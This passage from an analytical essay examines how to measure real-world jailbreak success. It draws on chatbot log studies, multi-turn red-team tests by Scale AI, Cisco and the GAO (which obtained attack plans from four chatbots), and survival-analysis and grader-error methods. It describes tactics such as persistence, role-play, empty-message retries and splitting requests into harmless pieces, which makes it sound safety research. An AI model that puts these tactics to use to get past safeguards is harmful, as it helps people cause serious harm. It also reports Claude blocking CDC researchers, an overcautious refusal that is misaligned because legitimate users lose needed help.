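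It can also misclassify a public prompt as private. A safety researcher testing the tool found a prompt that seemed new because none of the 666 listed prompts closely resembled it. An internet search showed that the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper had already documented it.

Dates can rule out some false matches. If a user sent a prompt in May and it first appeared on a forum in July, the user didn't copy it from that forum post. Researchers can check this in WildChat but not in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no timestamps. Even when the dates fit, a match doesn't show where the user found the prompt, since the same text may be on several websites.

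Occasionally the message itself suggests where the user found the prompt. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, includes a WildChat message that begins with a line recommending a DAN prompt and saying it came from GitHub, followed by the prompt itself. The line reads like advice to other people, so the user probably copied someone's whole post, including the introduction.

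None of these studies combines all three steps, so there is no good estimate of how many jailbreak attempts in either collection were copies, loose imitations or original work.

### Tactics mined from conversations

Searching for shared tactics instead of matching text can detect looser imitation. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, read roughly 200 jailbreak prompts from the two collections and listed 35 tactics, such as role-play or a misleading reason for the request. They then used GPT-4 to separate the underlying request from the tactics in 16,854 prompts and name any new tactics. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, which they grouped into 5,688 distinct kinds.

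The same process found only 510 kinds of tactics in the 666 public prompts. That suggests users invent many more tactics than they publish, but the researchers also examined 25 times as many prompts from conversations, so they would have found more kinds there anyway. GPT-4 may also have counted some ordinary features of writing as tactics. For example, a user who demands an unusual format might be trying to distract the model or might simply want that format.

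The selection of prompts introduces other errors. Jiang and colleagues started with messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, so they would have missed most polite attacks. They then kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training. Their collection therefore omits prompts that failed on that model, and it doesn't show whether a prompt worked on the model the user was talking to. It also excludes every conversation with more than one exchange, so it contains no replies to refusals.

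A second researcher testing JailbreakHunter searched WildChat, which then held over 500,000 conversations, for ones where the model seemed to refuse at first but later gave an answer that the moderation tool flagged. The researcher found 503. In one, the user sent the same jailbreak prompt again straight after the refusal, and it worked. In another, the user kept telling the model to stay in character until it complied.

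The search defined a refusal as a short first response containing a word or phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot". It would miss a long refusal or a safe completion, and might count an apology for something else as a refusal. More importantly, it left out users who persisted but never got a flagged answer, so the 503 conversations show that persistence sometimes worked, but not how often.

### How often users try again

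Kireyev's study, published in November 2026, comes closest to measuring what users do after a refusal. It covers conversations from both collections in which the opening message had at least a slight sign of sensitive content. An AI judge identified those in which the model's first response was a refusal. Of the users who replied to the refusal, 58.3% repeated or rephrased the request, 19.5% escalated, for example with a role-play prompt or a threat, and 9.8% changed the subject.

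These percentages leave out the users who never wrote back. The 13 groups of conversations in Kireyev's main analysis contain 22,242 refusals, and in only 3,046 of them, or 13.7%, did the user send another message. Combining the figures gives a fuller picture:

| What the user did in that conversation | Approximate number | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 19,196 | 86.3% |
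| Repeated or rephrased the request | 1,550 | 7.0% |
| Escalated | 520 | 2.3% |
| Sent an empty message | 395 | 1.8% |
| Changed the subject | 260 | 1.2% |
| Complained | 215 | 1.0% |
| Anything else, including thanks | 115 | 0.5% |

About one refusal in nine led to another try in the same conversation, if empty messages count as tries. They probably should, because an empty message makes the model respond again, and a spot check found that the new response often contained what the model had just refused to provide. Empty messages were especially common with GPT-3.5, where they made up 41% of the messages sent after a refusal.

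Many people send a chatbot one message and leave even when they get an answer, so most of the users who left after a refusal didn't leave because of it. Kireyev estimated the effect of refusals by using the randomness in models' responses. For instance, one request for fan fiction appeared ten times in identical words, and the same version of GPT-4 refused it nine times and answered it once. Comparing many such cases shows how users react to a refusal when the request is much the same.

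In seven of the 13 groups, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In the largest group, which used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, the figures imply that about 28% of refused users would have continued if they had got an answer, while about 14% did.

A user who leaves a conversation may still try again in another one. The person who pasted the DAN prompt with the line about GitHub sent identical text in two WildChat conversations within a month. They abandoned the conversation where the model refused and continued the one where it answered. This seems to have been common. In the three largest WildChat groups, roughly four fifths of the closely matched pairs of prompts, one refused and one answered, came from a single address. The 86.3% is therefore an upper limit on how many people gave up, and the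 true share could be much lower.

The end of a conversation also doesn't show why the user stopped. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) makes this point about WildChat conversations in general, where a user may stop because the answer was good enough or because the approach seemed hopeless. Both explanations are possible after a partial refusal.

The figures also depend on what the judge counted as a refusal. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89% of responses, but in one group of GPT-4o-mini conversations it labeled 82% of the first judge's refusals as answers. Estimates of refusal rates vary for the same reason. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M are refusals, while Kireyev's rates for individual models range from 6% to 22%.

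### What users say about their own attempts

Surveys avoid the problem of linking conversations. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 13.7% said they had once tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had intentionally refused, and 14.0% said they had done so several times.

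Those percentages are shares of the 834 people who answered an earlier question about whether a chatbot had ever refused them, not of all 906. Of those people, 483 had never been refused, so they did not get the question about whether they had tried to get round a refusal. Among the 338 who answered that question, 114 had tried once and 117 several times, 68% in total. The survey covered only whether people had tried, so it gives no success rate.

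This looks very different from the one in nine in Kireyev's data, but the survey measured whether people had *ever* tried again. Someone who tries again after 11% of refusals has about a 69% chance of doing so at least once in ten refusals. This can explain only part of the difference, because more than half of the people who had met a refusal said it had happened only once. People may also forget refusals they didn't care about, and the survey counts tries made in a later conversation.

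Their motives were mostly ordinary. Of the 231 people who had tried, 129 wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted particular information. Many gave more than one reason. The paper reports that 191 people gave only one, but its other figures add up only if that number was 126. One person was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

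The survey can't separate these people from real attackers, because "particular information" could mean almost anything, the questionnaire didn't list crime as a motive, and few people would have admitted to it.

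## Tests in which the tester keeps trying after a refusal

After most refusals in Kireyev's data, the user sent nothing more in that conversation. Professional testers keep trying, because their job is to find a way past the refusal. Their results show what a determined person can get from a model, but not how many attackers are that determined.

### Human testers and automated attacks in 2024

Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, published an early comparison of persistent people and automated attacks, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). It tested defences that had looked strong against single-message automated attacks, which reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Human testers, who could read each answer before writing the next message, succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench,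 a standard set of forbidden requests.

The comparison switched from programs to human attackers and from one message to a whole conversation. The success rates therefore can't show how much of the gap between them came from persistence and how much from human skill.

Scale AI released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 each. That average would underestimate the effort a jailbreak takes, because the collection leaves out failed conversations, and a tester may have had several of those before succeeding.

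The models in that study are long out of date, but in the 2026 red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, attacks that adapted to the model's replies also did better than fixed ones.

### Cisco's five-turn conversations

Cisco ran a larger comparison of commercial models in July 2026. According to The Next Web, its researchers tried to get information about biological weapons from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns (a turn is one message and the model's reply). Success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, depending on the model.

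The range doesn't show how many conversations each figure is based on. Seven successes in eight conversations and 880 in 1,000 both round to 88%, but the first result could easily be luck. The rates also depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a success. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from the history of a Soviet programme to laboratory instructions, so an 88% success rate doesn't mean that 88% of the conversations would have helped someone make a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues found that a stricter judge can lower a success rate sharply.

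Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, concluded that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. The test only partly supports this, because five turns is not much persistence. Scale AI's successful conversations averaged more than five turns, so a five-turn limit would have ended some of them before they succeeded. The attacks that succeeded 8% of the time against one model might have succeeded more often in longer conversations.

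### The Government Accountability Office's tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, kept trying for much longer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used AI platforms. GAO dates the tests to spring 2026, and Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) puts them in May.

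GAO chose two scenarios with experts' help: a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. Investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The companies didn't know about the tests at the time.

All four platforms produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the study, left out this caution when she said that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". A terrorist might take more or less time than GAO's investigators did.

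Each chatbot refused at first, but GAO got past every refusal with what it calls common techniques. It doesn't say what they were. One platform locked GAO's account, but only after providing the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. In both cases, a user who had saved each answer as it arrived would still have had all of them.

GAO reported that all four platforms helped its investigators, who kept trying after the first refusal. If the investigators had stopped there, as the group asking Gemini for a denial-of-service tool did in 2024, GAO could have reported that all four platforms refused to help a terrorist.

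### How GAO judged the plans

GAO asked whether it could verify that the information was enough to plan and carry out an attack. This is a stricter test than in most jailbreak studies, where a judge only reads the answers. GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans they could check safely, then checked those parts through research, interviews and surveillance. One person it consulted commanded a big-city fire department's bomb squad.

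Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who presented the findings, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026).

The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that investigators visited the sites and found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have made the targets in another hard to see. An attacker who visited the same places would have noticed both problems. A beginner would find it much harder to spot a mistake in instructions for building a bomb, and can't ask a bomb squad commander to check them. The experts' approval shows that the information was good, but a real attacker would have had to act on it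 without knowing that.

According to GAO, the information wasn't new, but the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. This is a reasonable objection to the claim about time, because GAO would have needed a second group of investigators with the same task, the same 12 hours and no chatbot to support that claim.

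The objection weakens the finding about safeguards less, because the platforms gave this information after first refusing to, and no control group is needed to establish that. A control group would show how much the disclosure mattered to an attacker.

### What happened to 300 prompts

Walsh also described a discussion with one of the four companies about more than 300 prompts GAO had submitted. The company's representatives said about a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused, and a third had led the model to steer the user towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, adding that GAO still got the information it wanted.

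A redirection withholds the requested help, so by the definition used here the model refused about 200 times. Taken literally, the company's three categories cover every answer and include no harmful ones. The company may have rounded its figures and so left out a few harmful answers. Or the plan may have been assembled from answers that each looked harmless, as the Iranian developer's malware was in Anthropic's report.

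Either way, the company and GAO could describe the same log very differently:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Outright refusals, by prompt | about 33% |
| Refusals and redirections, by prompt | about 67% |
| Harmful answers, by prompt, using the company's categories | close to 0% |
| Tests that ended with a viable plan | 1 out of 1 |

The last row matters most for a planned bombing, because an attacker needs only one workable plan and can ignore every refusal before it. The first two rows are still useful to the company, since 200 refusals in one account would be a strong signal that someone should review it.

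### What four tests can show

One success per platform proves that success is possible, but little else. A different investigator might have spent 12 hours on the same platform and failed. By the method used to set an upper limit on the success rate of Google's "handful" of failed jailbreaks, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. If all four platforms shared the same rate, four successes out of four would be compatible with a rate as low as 47%.

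The results also can't be used to rank the platforms, because the two that planned bombings were given a different task from the two that planned attacks on the grid, and GAO hasn't published which were which. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models and told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings, though it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. GAO also kept its prompts secret for safety, which is sensible with bomb-making instructions, but outside researchers therefore can't repeat the tests or check how hard the investigators had to try.

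SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account, which the company treats as lower risk and moderates under different rules. The result might not hold for a free account in another country. But attackers can easily get a paid account, and they have a good reason to do so if it makes the model easier to jailbreak. Someone planning a first attack may also have no record that would mark the account as suspicious.

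Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. The results therefore apply to the platforms as they were in the spring. Repeating the tests on current models would show whether the improvements stop a persistent tester or only slow them down.

### Are persistent testers a good guide to attackers?

Testers differ from attackers in ways that make jailbreaks look easier than they are in practice. GAO paid its investigators to keep trying, and they risked only lost time and locked accounts. A person who was really planning a bombing might stop after the first refusal for fear that the company had called the police. Hassan wants to require AI companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. Such a law could deter real attackers without changing the results of government tests.

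Real attackers also have alternatives that a test rules out. GAO's investigators had to get the plan from the platform they were testing. Someone prepared to argue with a chatbot for 12 hours could instead spend that time on a search engine or switch to an unrestricted model, as the Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs did. If these alternatives work just as well, a chatbot that keeps refusing delays the attacker but doesn't prevent much.

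Companies that try to stop every determined tester will also turn away more people with good reasons to ask. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. Walsh said that this technology cannot currently determine the motive behind a question.

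The main reason for testers to keep trying after a refusal is that one person can do a lot of damage. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to build a bomb and 999 leave after the first refusal, the one who keeps trying may kill dozens of people, and an average over all 1,000 would hide that risk. For spam or petty fraud, where the harm grows with the number of people doing it, the behaviour of typical users is a better guide.

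Some people use AI to plan violence, though it isn't clear how often refusals hinder them. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, but it doesn't say whether the models refused them at first.

Some attackers are also more persistent than any tester. GAO's investigators had a plan from each platform within half a day, but an attacker can work for months, open new accounts after a ban and learn from people who have already succeeded. A tester's failure is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would fail, though if a tester succeeds with common techniques, others can probably do the same.

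One person's persistence can also save other people effort, for example when someone posts a jailbreak prompt that works. A long conversation is harder to reuse than a single prompt, because each message depends on the model's last reply. But an account of what worked can still spare the next person most of the failed attempts, and a program can make the remaining attempts.

Persistent testing is most informative about rare, severe harms, and it would be more informative if testers reported how the whole system responded to them. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can be defeated. An account ban is one of those layers, and how much it helps depends on when it comes. A ban after 50 prompts would have ended a test that needed 300. In GAO's test, the ban came after the investigators already had their plan.

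## Measuring real-world success when many attackers stop after a refusal

Paid testers keep going after a refusal, while many attackers leave, so the same model can have a high success rate in a test and a low one in use. In the documented cases, no observer could see both the full number of attackers and everything each of them did next:

| Observer | People observed | Product | Seen after a refusal | Missed |
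|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, January 2025 | Government-backed groups it already tracked | Gemini web app | Further prompts from accounts it could link to a group | Unknown attackers; other companies' models |
| Google, November 2025 | Selected state-backed groups | Gemini | New cover stories on the same service | Attackers who left quietly |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | The most notable operations it disrupted | Claude | Later sessions, new accounts and some moves to other models | Typical misuse; undetected attackers |
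| Cisco Talos, August 2026 | Attackers who exposed their logs by accident | Mostly coding agents | Arguments, new sessions and changes of model on one computer | Careful attackers; other devices |
| Creo and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly visitors to free research chatbots | Many models, mostly from 2023 and 2024 | Replies in the same conversation | Later conversations by the same person |
| GAO, spring 2026 | Investigators whose job was to keep trying | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Every further attempt | Anyone who would have stopped or switched |

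Averaging these cases would not give a real-world success rate, because each observer missed different people. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that the researcher has to define first. The definition needs a rule for what counts as success, a description of the requests attackers make, and the conditions they work under, such as how many tries they get.

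In a laboratory, the researcher decides when attempts stop, but in real use each attacker decides. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched success rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Readers would make the same mistake if they compared one company's successes per attempt with another's successes per person.

### Four ways to count success

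Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for forbidden help. Eighty paste in one public jailbreak prompt, which has a 5% chance of working, and quit if the chatbot refuses. The other 20 make up to ten attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, and stop when one works. For now, any answer to the forbidden request counts as a success.

On average, four of the 80 copiers succeed. A persistent attacker has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of failing ten times in a row, or about 10.7%, so 17.9 of the 20 succeed. That makes 21.9 successes in all. (The fractions are averages over many repetitions of the example.)

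The persistent attackers average about 4.5 attempts each, because most of them succeed before their tenth. Their 89 attempts and the copiers' 80 add up to 169. If the persistent attackers make two attempts per session, there are about 130 sessions in total.

| What is counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 21.9 | 169 | 12.9% |
| Sessions | 21.9 | 130 | 16.9% |
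| People, on this service | 21.9 | 100 | 21.9% |
| People, across all services | at least 21.9 | 100 | at least 21.9% |

The rate per attempt measures how often jailbreak attempts get past the safeguards. The rate per person on one service measures what share of attackers that service helped, and the rate across all services measures what share got help from any service. If the company can tell which accounts belong to the same person, it can calculate every rate except the one across all services from its own records.

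The rate per session depends on how attempts are grouped into sessions. It would equal the rate per person, 21.9%, if each persistent attacker made all ten tries in one session, and the rate per attempt, 12.9%, if every try started a new session. The 32.9% implied by Creo and colleagues' data is a rate per conversation, so it wouldn't be comparable with a rate per person even if its scoring problems were fixed.

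### The rate if nobody quit

A company may also want to know how many of the 100 would have succeeded if they had all kept trying. This would matter if, for example, someone released a program that retried automatically, because copiers could then keep trying without extra effort.

With ten tries at 5% each, a copier has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance of succeeding at least once, or 40.1%. On average, 32.1 of the 80 copiers would succeed, and adding the 17.9 persistent attackers who succeed brings the success rate per person to 50.0%.

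But the overall success rate per attempt would fall from 12.9% to 6.8%, because the copiers would now make 642 attempts, most of them failures. A company that published only this rate would appear to have nearly halved its problem, even though more than twice as many people had obtained forbidden help.

The 50.0% figure is also based on the assumption that each try by a copier has an independent 5% chance of success. That might be roughly true if the copiers used a different public prompt each time. If they kept resending the same prompt and a filter recognised it, nine more tries would add almost no successes and the rate would stay near 21.9%.

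A single-message test can't replace a test of how models hold up against persistent attackers. Cisco researchers tested 15 commercial models with both single messages and conversations, and *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that the two tests ranked the models differently. Cisco reports that single-message success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%. A buyer choosing the safest model would need to know whether to expect attackers who stop after one message or attackers who keep trying.

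### Counting tries until the first success

Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying the time until an event. Medical researchers use it to measure how long patients live after a treatment or how long they go before a disease returns. For jailbreaks, the event is the first success, and the number of tries can replace time.

Two quantities are enough to describe the process. The hazard, *h*(*s*), is the probability that an attacker succeeds on try *s*, given that every earlier try failed. The discovery function, *D*(*s*), is the probability that the attacker has succeeded by try *s*:

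*D*(*s*) = 1 − (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*s*))

In the example, a persistent attacker's hazard is 20% on every try, so *D*(1) is 20%, *D*(2) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, and *D*(10) is 89.3%.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to AI agents. Its automated tester invents a harmless-looking persona, divides a forbidden task into steps and works through them in conversation. If the agent refuses or fails, the tester adapts its next message. It can try up to ten of these strategies per task, each with up to ten turns.

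The researchers tested agents on 44 forbidden tasks, each worded four ways, and scored the agents partly on how many parts of a task they carried out, such as using the right tools in the right order. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 when given the request in a single prompt, 67.8 when the tester could try five strategies and 72.7 when the tester could try ten, so most of the gain came within the first five.

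They also propose summarizing the whole curve in one number, the sum of *D*(*s*) over all tries. Suppose testers eventually jailbreak two models on half of their tasks, always on the first try with one model and on the tenth with the other. Both models have a 50% success rate after ten tries. But the sum is 5.0 for the first model, because *D*(*s*) is 0.5 on all ten tries, and only 0.5 for the second, because *D*(*s*) is 0 until the tenth. An attacker with little patience would find the second model much harder to jailbreak.

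This works in a test because the automated tester stops only when it succeeds or runs out of tries, whereas a person might quit out of boredom or fear. The researchers therefore know how every task ended within the limit they set.

### Why quitting breaks the usual assumption

Real attackers can leave at any point. In survival analysis, a record is censored if observation ends before the event happens. For example, a patient who moves away during a cancer study is censored at their last appointment, because the researchers know only that the cancer hadn't returned by then.

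The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival curve, uses each censored record until it ends. At each step, it calculates the hazard from the people still under observation. According to *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials*, the result is unbiased only if people who leave have the same prospects as those who stay.

In the invented example they don't. On the first try, eight of the 100 attackers succeed, four from each group, so the hazard is 8%. The 76 unsuccessful copiers then leave. Only persistent attackers remain, and their hazard is 20% on each later try. An analyst who treats the copiers as censored would calculate:

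*D*(10) = 1 − 0.92 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 87.7%

If everyone had kept trying, the true figure would have been 50.0%. The calculation is wrong because it uses a 20% chance of success on each later try for the 76 people who stopped, when their chance would have been only 5%.

The hazard appears to jump from 8% to 20% although nobody has become better at jailbreaking. If the copiers had stayed, the success rate on the second try would have been 7.6%, slightly lower than on the first, because some of the more capable attackers would already have succeeded and stopped. An analyst who saw the jump in real data might mistake the departure of weaker attackers for attackers learning quickly from a refusal.

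Conversely, if the most skilled attackers left early because they had good alternatives, the results from those who stayed would make the service look safer than it was. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a similar problem with patients who change hospitals because their treatment isn't working. They disappear from the first hospital's records just as they become more likely to stop taking the drug.

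Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) suggest in *Survival Analysis Part IV* checking how much the missing people could matter by assuming the best and worst outcomes for them. In the example, the success rate would be 21.9% if none of the 76 would ever have succeeded, and 97.9% if all of them would have. This range is too wide to be of much use, but it accurately reflects what the service's records can show about persistence.

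Researchers sometimes choose one of these assumptions in advance. Clark and colleagues mention a review of nicotine replacement trials that counted everyone lost to follow-up as still smoking. Counting every attacker who leaves as a failure gives a success rate of 21.9%. This is correct for the help attackers got from the service, but too low for the help they could have got by continuing.

For help actually received, leaving is better treated as an outcome than as missing data. Statisticians call outcomes that rule one another out "competing risks", and Clark and colleagues warn that the Kaplan–Meier method tends to overestimate how many people experience each one. The alternative, called cumulative incidence, counts everyone who started:

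| Outcome after up to ten tries | Share of the 100 attackers |
|---|---|
| Got an answer | 21.9% |
| Left after one refusal | 76.0% |
| Failed all ten times | 2.1% |

A company could publish these three figures without guessing what anyone would have done next.

Estimating the 50.0% takes more information. One common method gives extra weight to people who stayed even though others like them usually left. It can't be used in the example because no unsuccessful copier stays. If four of the 76 had continued, each could stand for 19 people, but the estimate would depend heavily on chance in those four attackers' results. They may also have stayed because they were more determined or skilled than the rest.

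The company could instead have testers resend the prompts that the copiers abandoned. Sending each one ten times to the same version of the model would show whether simple repetition works. The testers could then try the same forbidden request with other public prompts, which would better indicate what a persistent copier might achieve. Neither test would show what an inventive attacker might write after reading the refusal.

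Model updates can also violate the usual method's assumption that people who enter a study early have the same prospects as those who enter late. *Survival Analysis Part I* warns that improved treatment can make this assumption false. Attackers who tried GPT-3.5 before its November 2023 update had very different odds of success from those who tried it afterward, so an analyst shouldn't put both groups on the same curve. Comparing two models also requires care if one locks accounts sooner, because its attackers would have fewer chances to succeed and their records would end earlier.

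### What switching does to the rate

After one model refused, the Spanish-speaking actor in the Talos logs got the work done on an unrestricted model. If half of the 76 unsuccessful copiers did the same, another 38 people would get the help they wanted, bringing the total to 59.9, or about 60% of the attackers.

The first service still records 21.9%. That figure correctly measures the service's own answers, but it doesn't measure how many attackers were stopped. Most of the people who got help got it somewhere the company couldn't see.

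Switching also reduces the benefit of better safeguards. Suppose the company improves its service so that public jailbreak prompts never work and persistent attackers succeed on only 5% of tries. The success rate per person on its service falls by nearly two thirds, from 21.9% to 8.0%. All 80 copiers now fail, but half of them get help elsewhere, so the total number of people who obtain help falls by only a fifth, from 60 to 48.

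The improvement still matters because twelve fewer people get help, and some of those who switch lose time or have to manage with a weaker model. If the unrestricted model's instructions don't work, counting all 38 as successes would exaggerate the problem. To measure a success rate across all services, graders therefore need to apply the same standard to every model, including models whose answers no company keeps.

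Another measure is how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of this cost for four leading models. In July 2026, the most secure model cost more than a hundred times as much to jailbreak as the least secure. The tests produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

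A price is useful because it doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or when they give up. It also makes the effect of switching models easy to see, because an attacker who can use any of the four models only has to pay for the cheapest jailbreak. But it doesn't measure how many people would pay that price, and the prices are only upper estimates if a more skilled tester could have found a jailbreak for less.

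### Grading the answers

The example has so far treated every answer as a success. Suppose someone reads the answers that the 22 successful attackers received (rounding 21.9 to a whole number) and finds:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Complete, working help | 10 |
| Some of the help requested | 6 |
| On the subject but wrong or useless | 4 |
| Harmless information that the model should have given anyway | 2 |

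The success rate per person is 22% if any answer counts as a success, 16% if the answer has to be at least partly useful and harmful, and 10% if it has to be complete. All three figures are reasonable to publish if the rule for counting a success is stated with them.

The two people who asked for something harmless arguably aren't attackers, so a careful analyst would also remove them from the denominator. If an answer is useless, an expert who recognises this will try again, but a beginner may believe it and leave. A session that ends with an answer therefore didn't necessarily help the attacker.

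Companies have too many conversations for people to read them all, so they would need an automated grader. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human judgments on two sets of responses. The best grader, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions, weights each one and scores how well the response answers it.

In the library example from earlier, a request for a novel's ending might become three questions: who did it (weight 0.6), how (0.2) and why (0.2). A response that fully answers only the first would score 0.6, which JADES counts as a partial success because it falls between 0.25 and 0.75.

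JADES matched the human judgment on 92.3% of responses in one set and 95.2% in the other. Its developers created the first set, which could have given it an advantage, but the second came from the developers of the rival grader JailMeter. All the responses came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

High agreement can hide serious errors when most attacks fail. Another grader, JailbreakBench, graded 85.5% of the responses in the second set correctly, but more than a third of the responses it labeled as successful jailbreaks were not. Even JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failures in the first set as successes. At that error rate, a grader would add eight or nine false successes from the 147 failed attempts in the invented example. If it also detected every real success, the measured success rate per attempt would rise from 12.9% to 18.0%.

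Some graders make the opposite mistake. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI graders sort the same responses into four categories, including compliance and evasion. Several small models labeled compliant answers as evasion. One never used the compliance category in 900 responses, but still agreed with the reference grader 78.0% of the time.

In the invented example, a grader that called all 169 attempts failures would likewise be correct on 87% of them but report a success rate of zero.

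On Bin Safi's main sets of responses, the reported compliance rate varied by a factor of 22 to 25 depending on the grader. The share of responses that weren't refusals varied much less, by about 18 to 23 percentage points. Reporting both rates, with the number of responses in each category, would make it clear when a grader never labels a response a success. This requires no extra labelling because the grader has already produced the counts.

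In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that judges missed real successes and raised false alarms on the same set of responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would flag about 117 responses and the weakest language model would flag six or seven.

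Gao also added harmless-sounding text around harmful answers without changing the answers. This made each language model reverse its verdict between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. This is worrying for anyone grading real attacks, because a model that accepts a claim of permission may well begin with a warning about authorised use and then answer in full.

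A grader also has to assess what the person gained across all the responses. Grading each response separately could miss a success in a case like the Iranian developer's, where the malware came in harmless-looking pieces.

Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded requires expertise, and expert review is expensive. A company could have experts read a random sample of conversations, use their judgements to measure the automated grader's errors, and correct the overall success rate. The sample should include conversations labelled as failures, because otherwise the review won't find successes the grader missed.

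### Undetected attacks and linked accounts

A grader can judge only the conversations it receives, and successful attacks are harder to find than refusals. If the company in the example found every failed attempt but only half of the successful ones, it would count about 11 successes in 158 attempts and report a success rate of 6.9%, roughly half the true rate.

Reading random conversations would avoid this bias, but attacks may be too rare to find this way. If one conversation in 100,000 contained an attack, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The company could sample more heavily from conversations about subjects such as hacking or dangerous viruses, then correct for the oversampling when estimating how common attacks are. It would still have to read some conversations that seem unrelated, because attackers disguise their requests.

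Another check is to plant known attacks. Testers could jailbreak the model from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the analysts, who would then search as usual. If the analysts found half of the planted successes, their count of real ones might also be about half the true number. This estimate of the true number would be too low if real attackers were better than the testers at looking harmless.

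Calculating a rate per person also requires knowing which accounts belong to whom. Suppose the 20 persistent attackers in the example open a new account for every attempt. The company would count 169 people and calculate a rate of 12.9%. If they each kept one account, but all 80 copiers reached the chatbot through a reseller's single account, the company would count 21 people, about 19 of them successful, for a rate of about 90%.

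Google starts from known attackers, which limits how much it has to examine other users but misses attackers it doesn't already know about. To count every attacker, a company would have to compare details such as devices, payment cards and internet addresses across all its accounts, nearly all of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

Such a system could be misused or leak data, and it would make mistakes. Two people in one household might share an address, and a student might be mistaken for an attacker who had used the same college network. If the company bans accounts based on these links, innocent people could lose access to a service they depend on.

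A company could limit the intrusion by linking accounts only after a confirmed attack, deleting the links after a fixed period and publishing only totals. It would still miss some returning attackers, and should say so. Tracking people across companies would be more intrusive because the companies would have to exchange information about their users. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but this helps investigate particular threats and doesn't count everyone who switches companies.

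It may be better to give an approximate range for the success rate across all services than to build a system that tracks people everywhere. Recovered logs and confidential surveys could help estimate it, though neither would represent all attackers.

### What a useful report would state

News reports about misuse often give a number of users without the totals needed to interpret it. For example, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* describes hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Experts judged the information in some conversations dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. The article doesn't give the number of dangerous answers, the number of people ChatGPT refused, or the number who tried again after a refusal.

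For the 100 invented attackers, a useful report might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and product | One month on one chatbot, with no model update |
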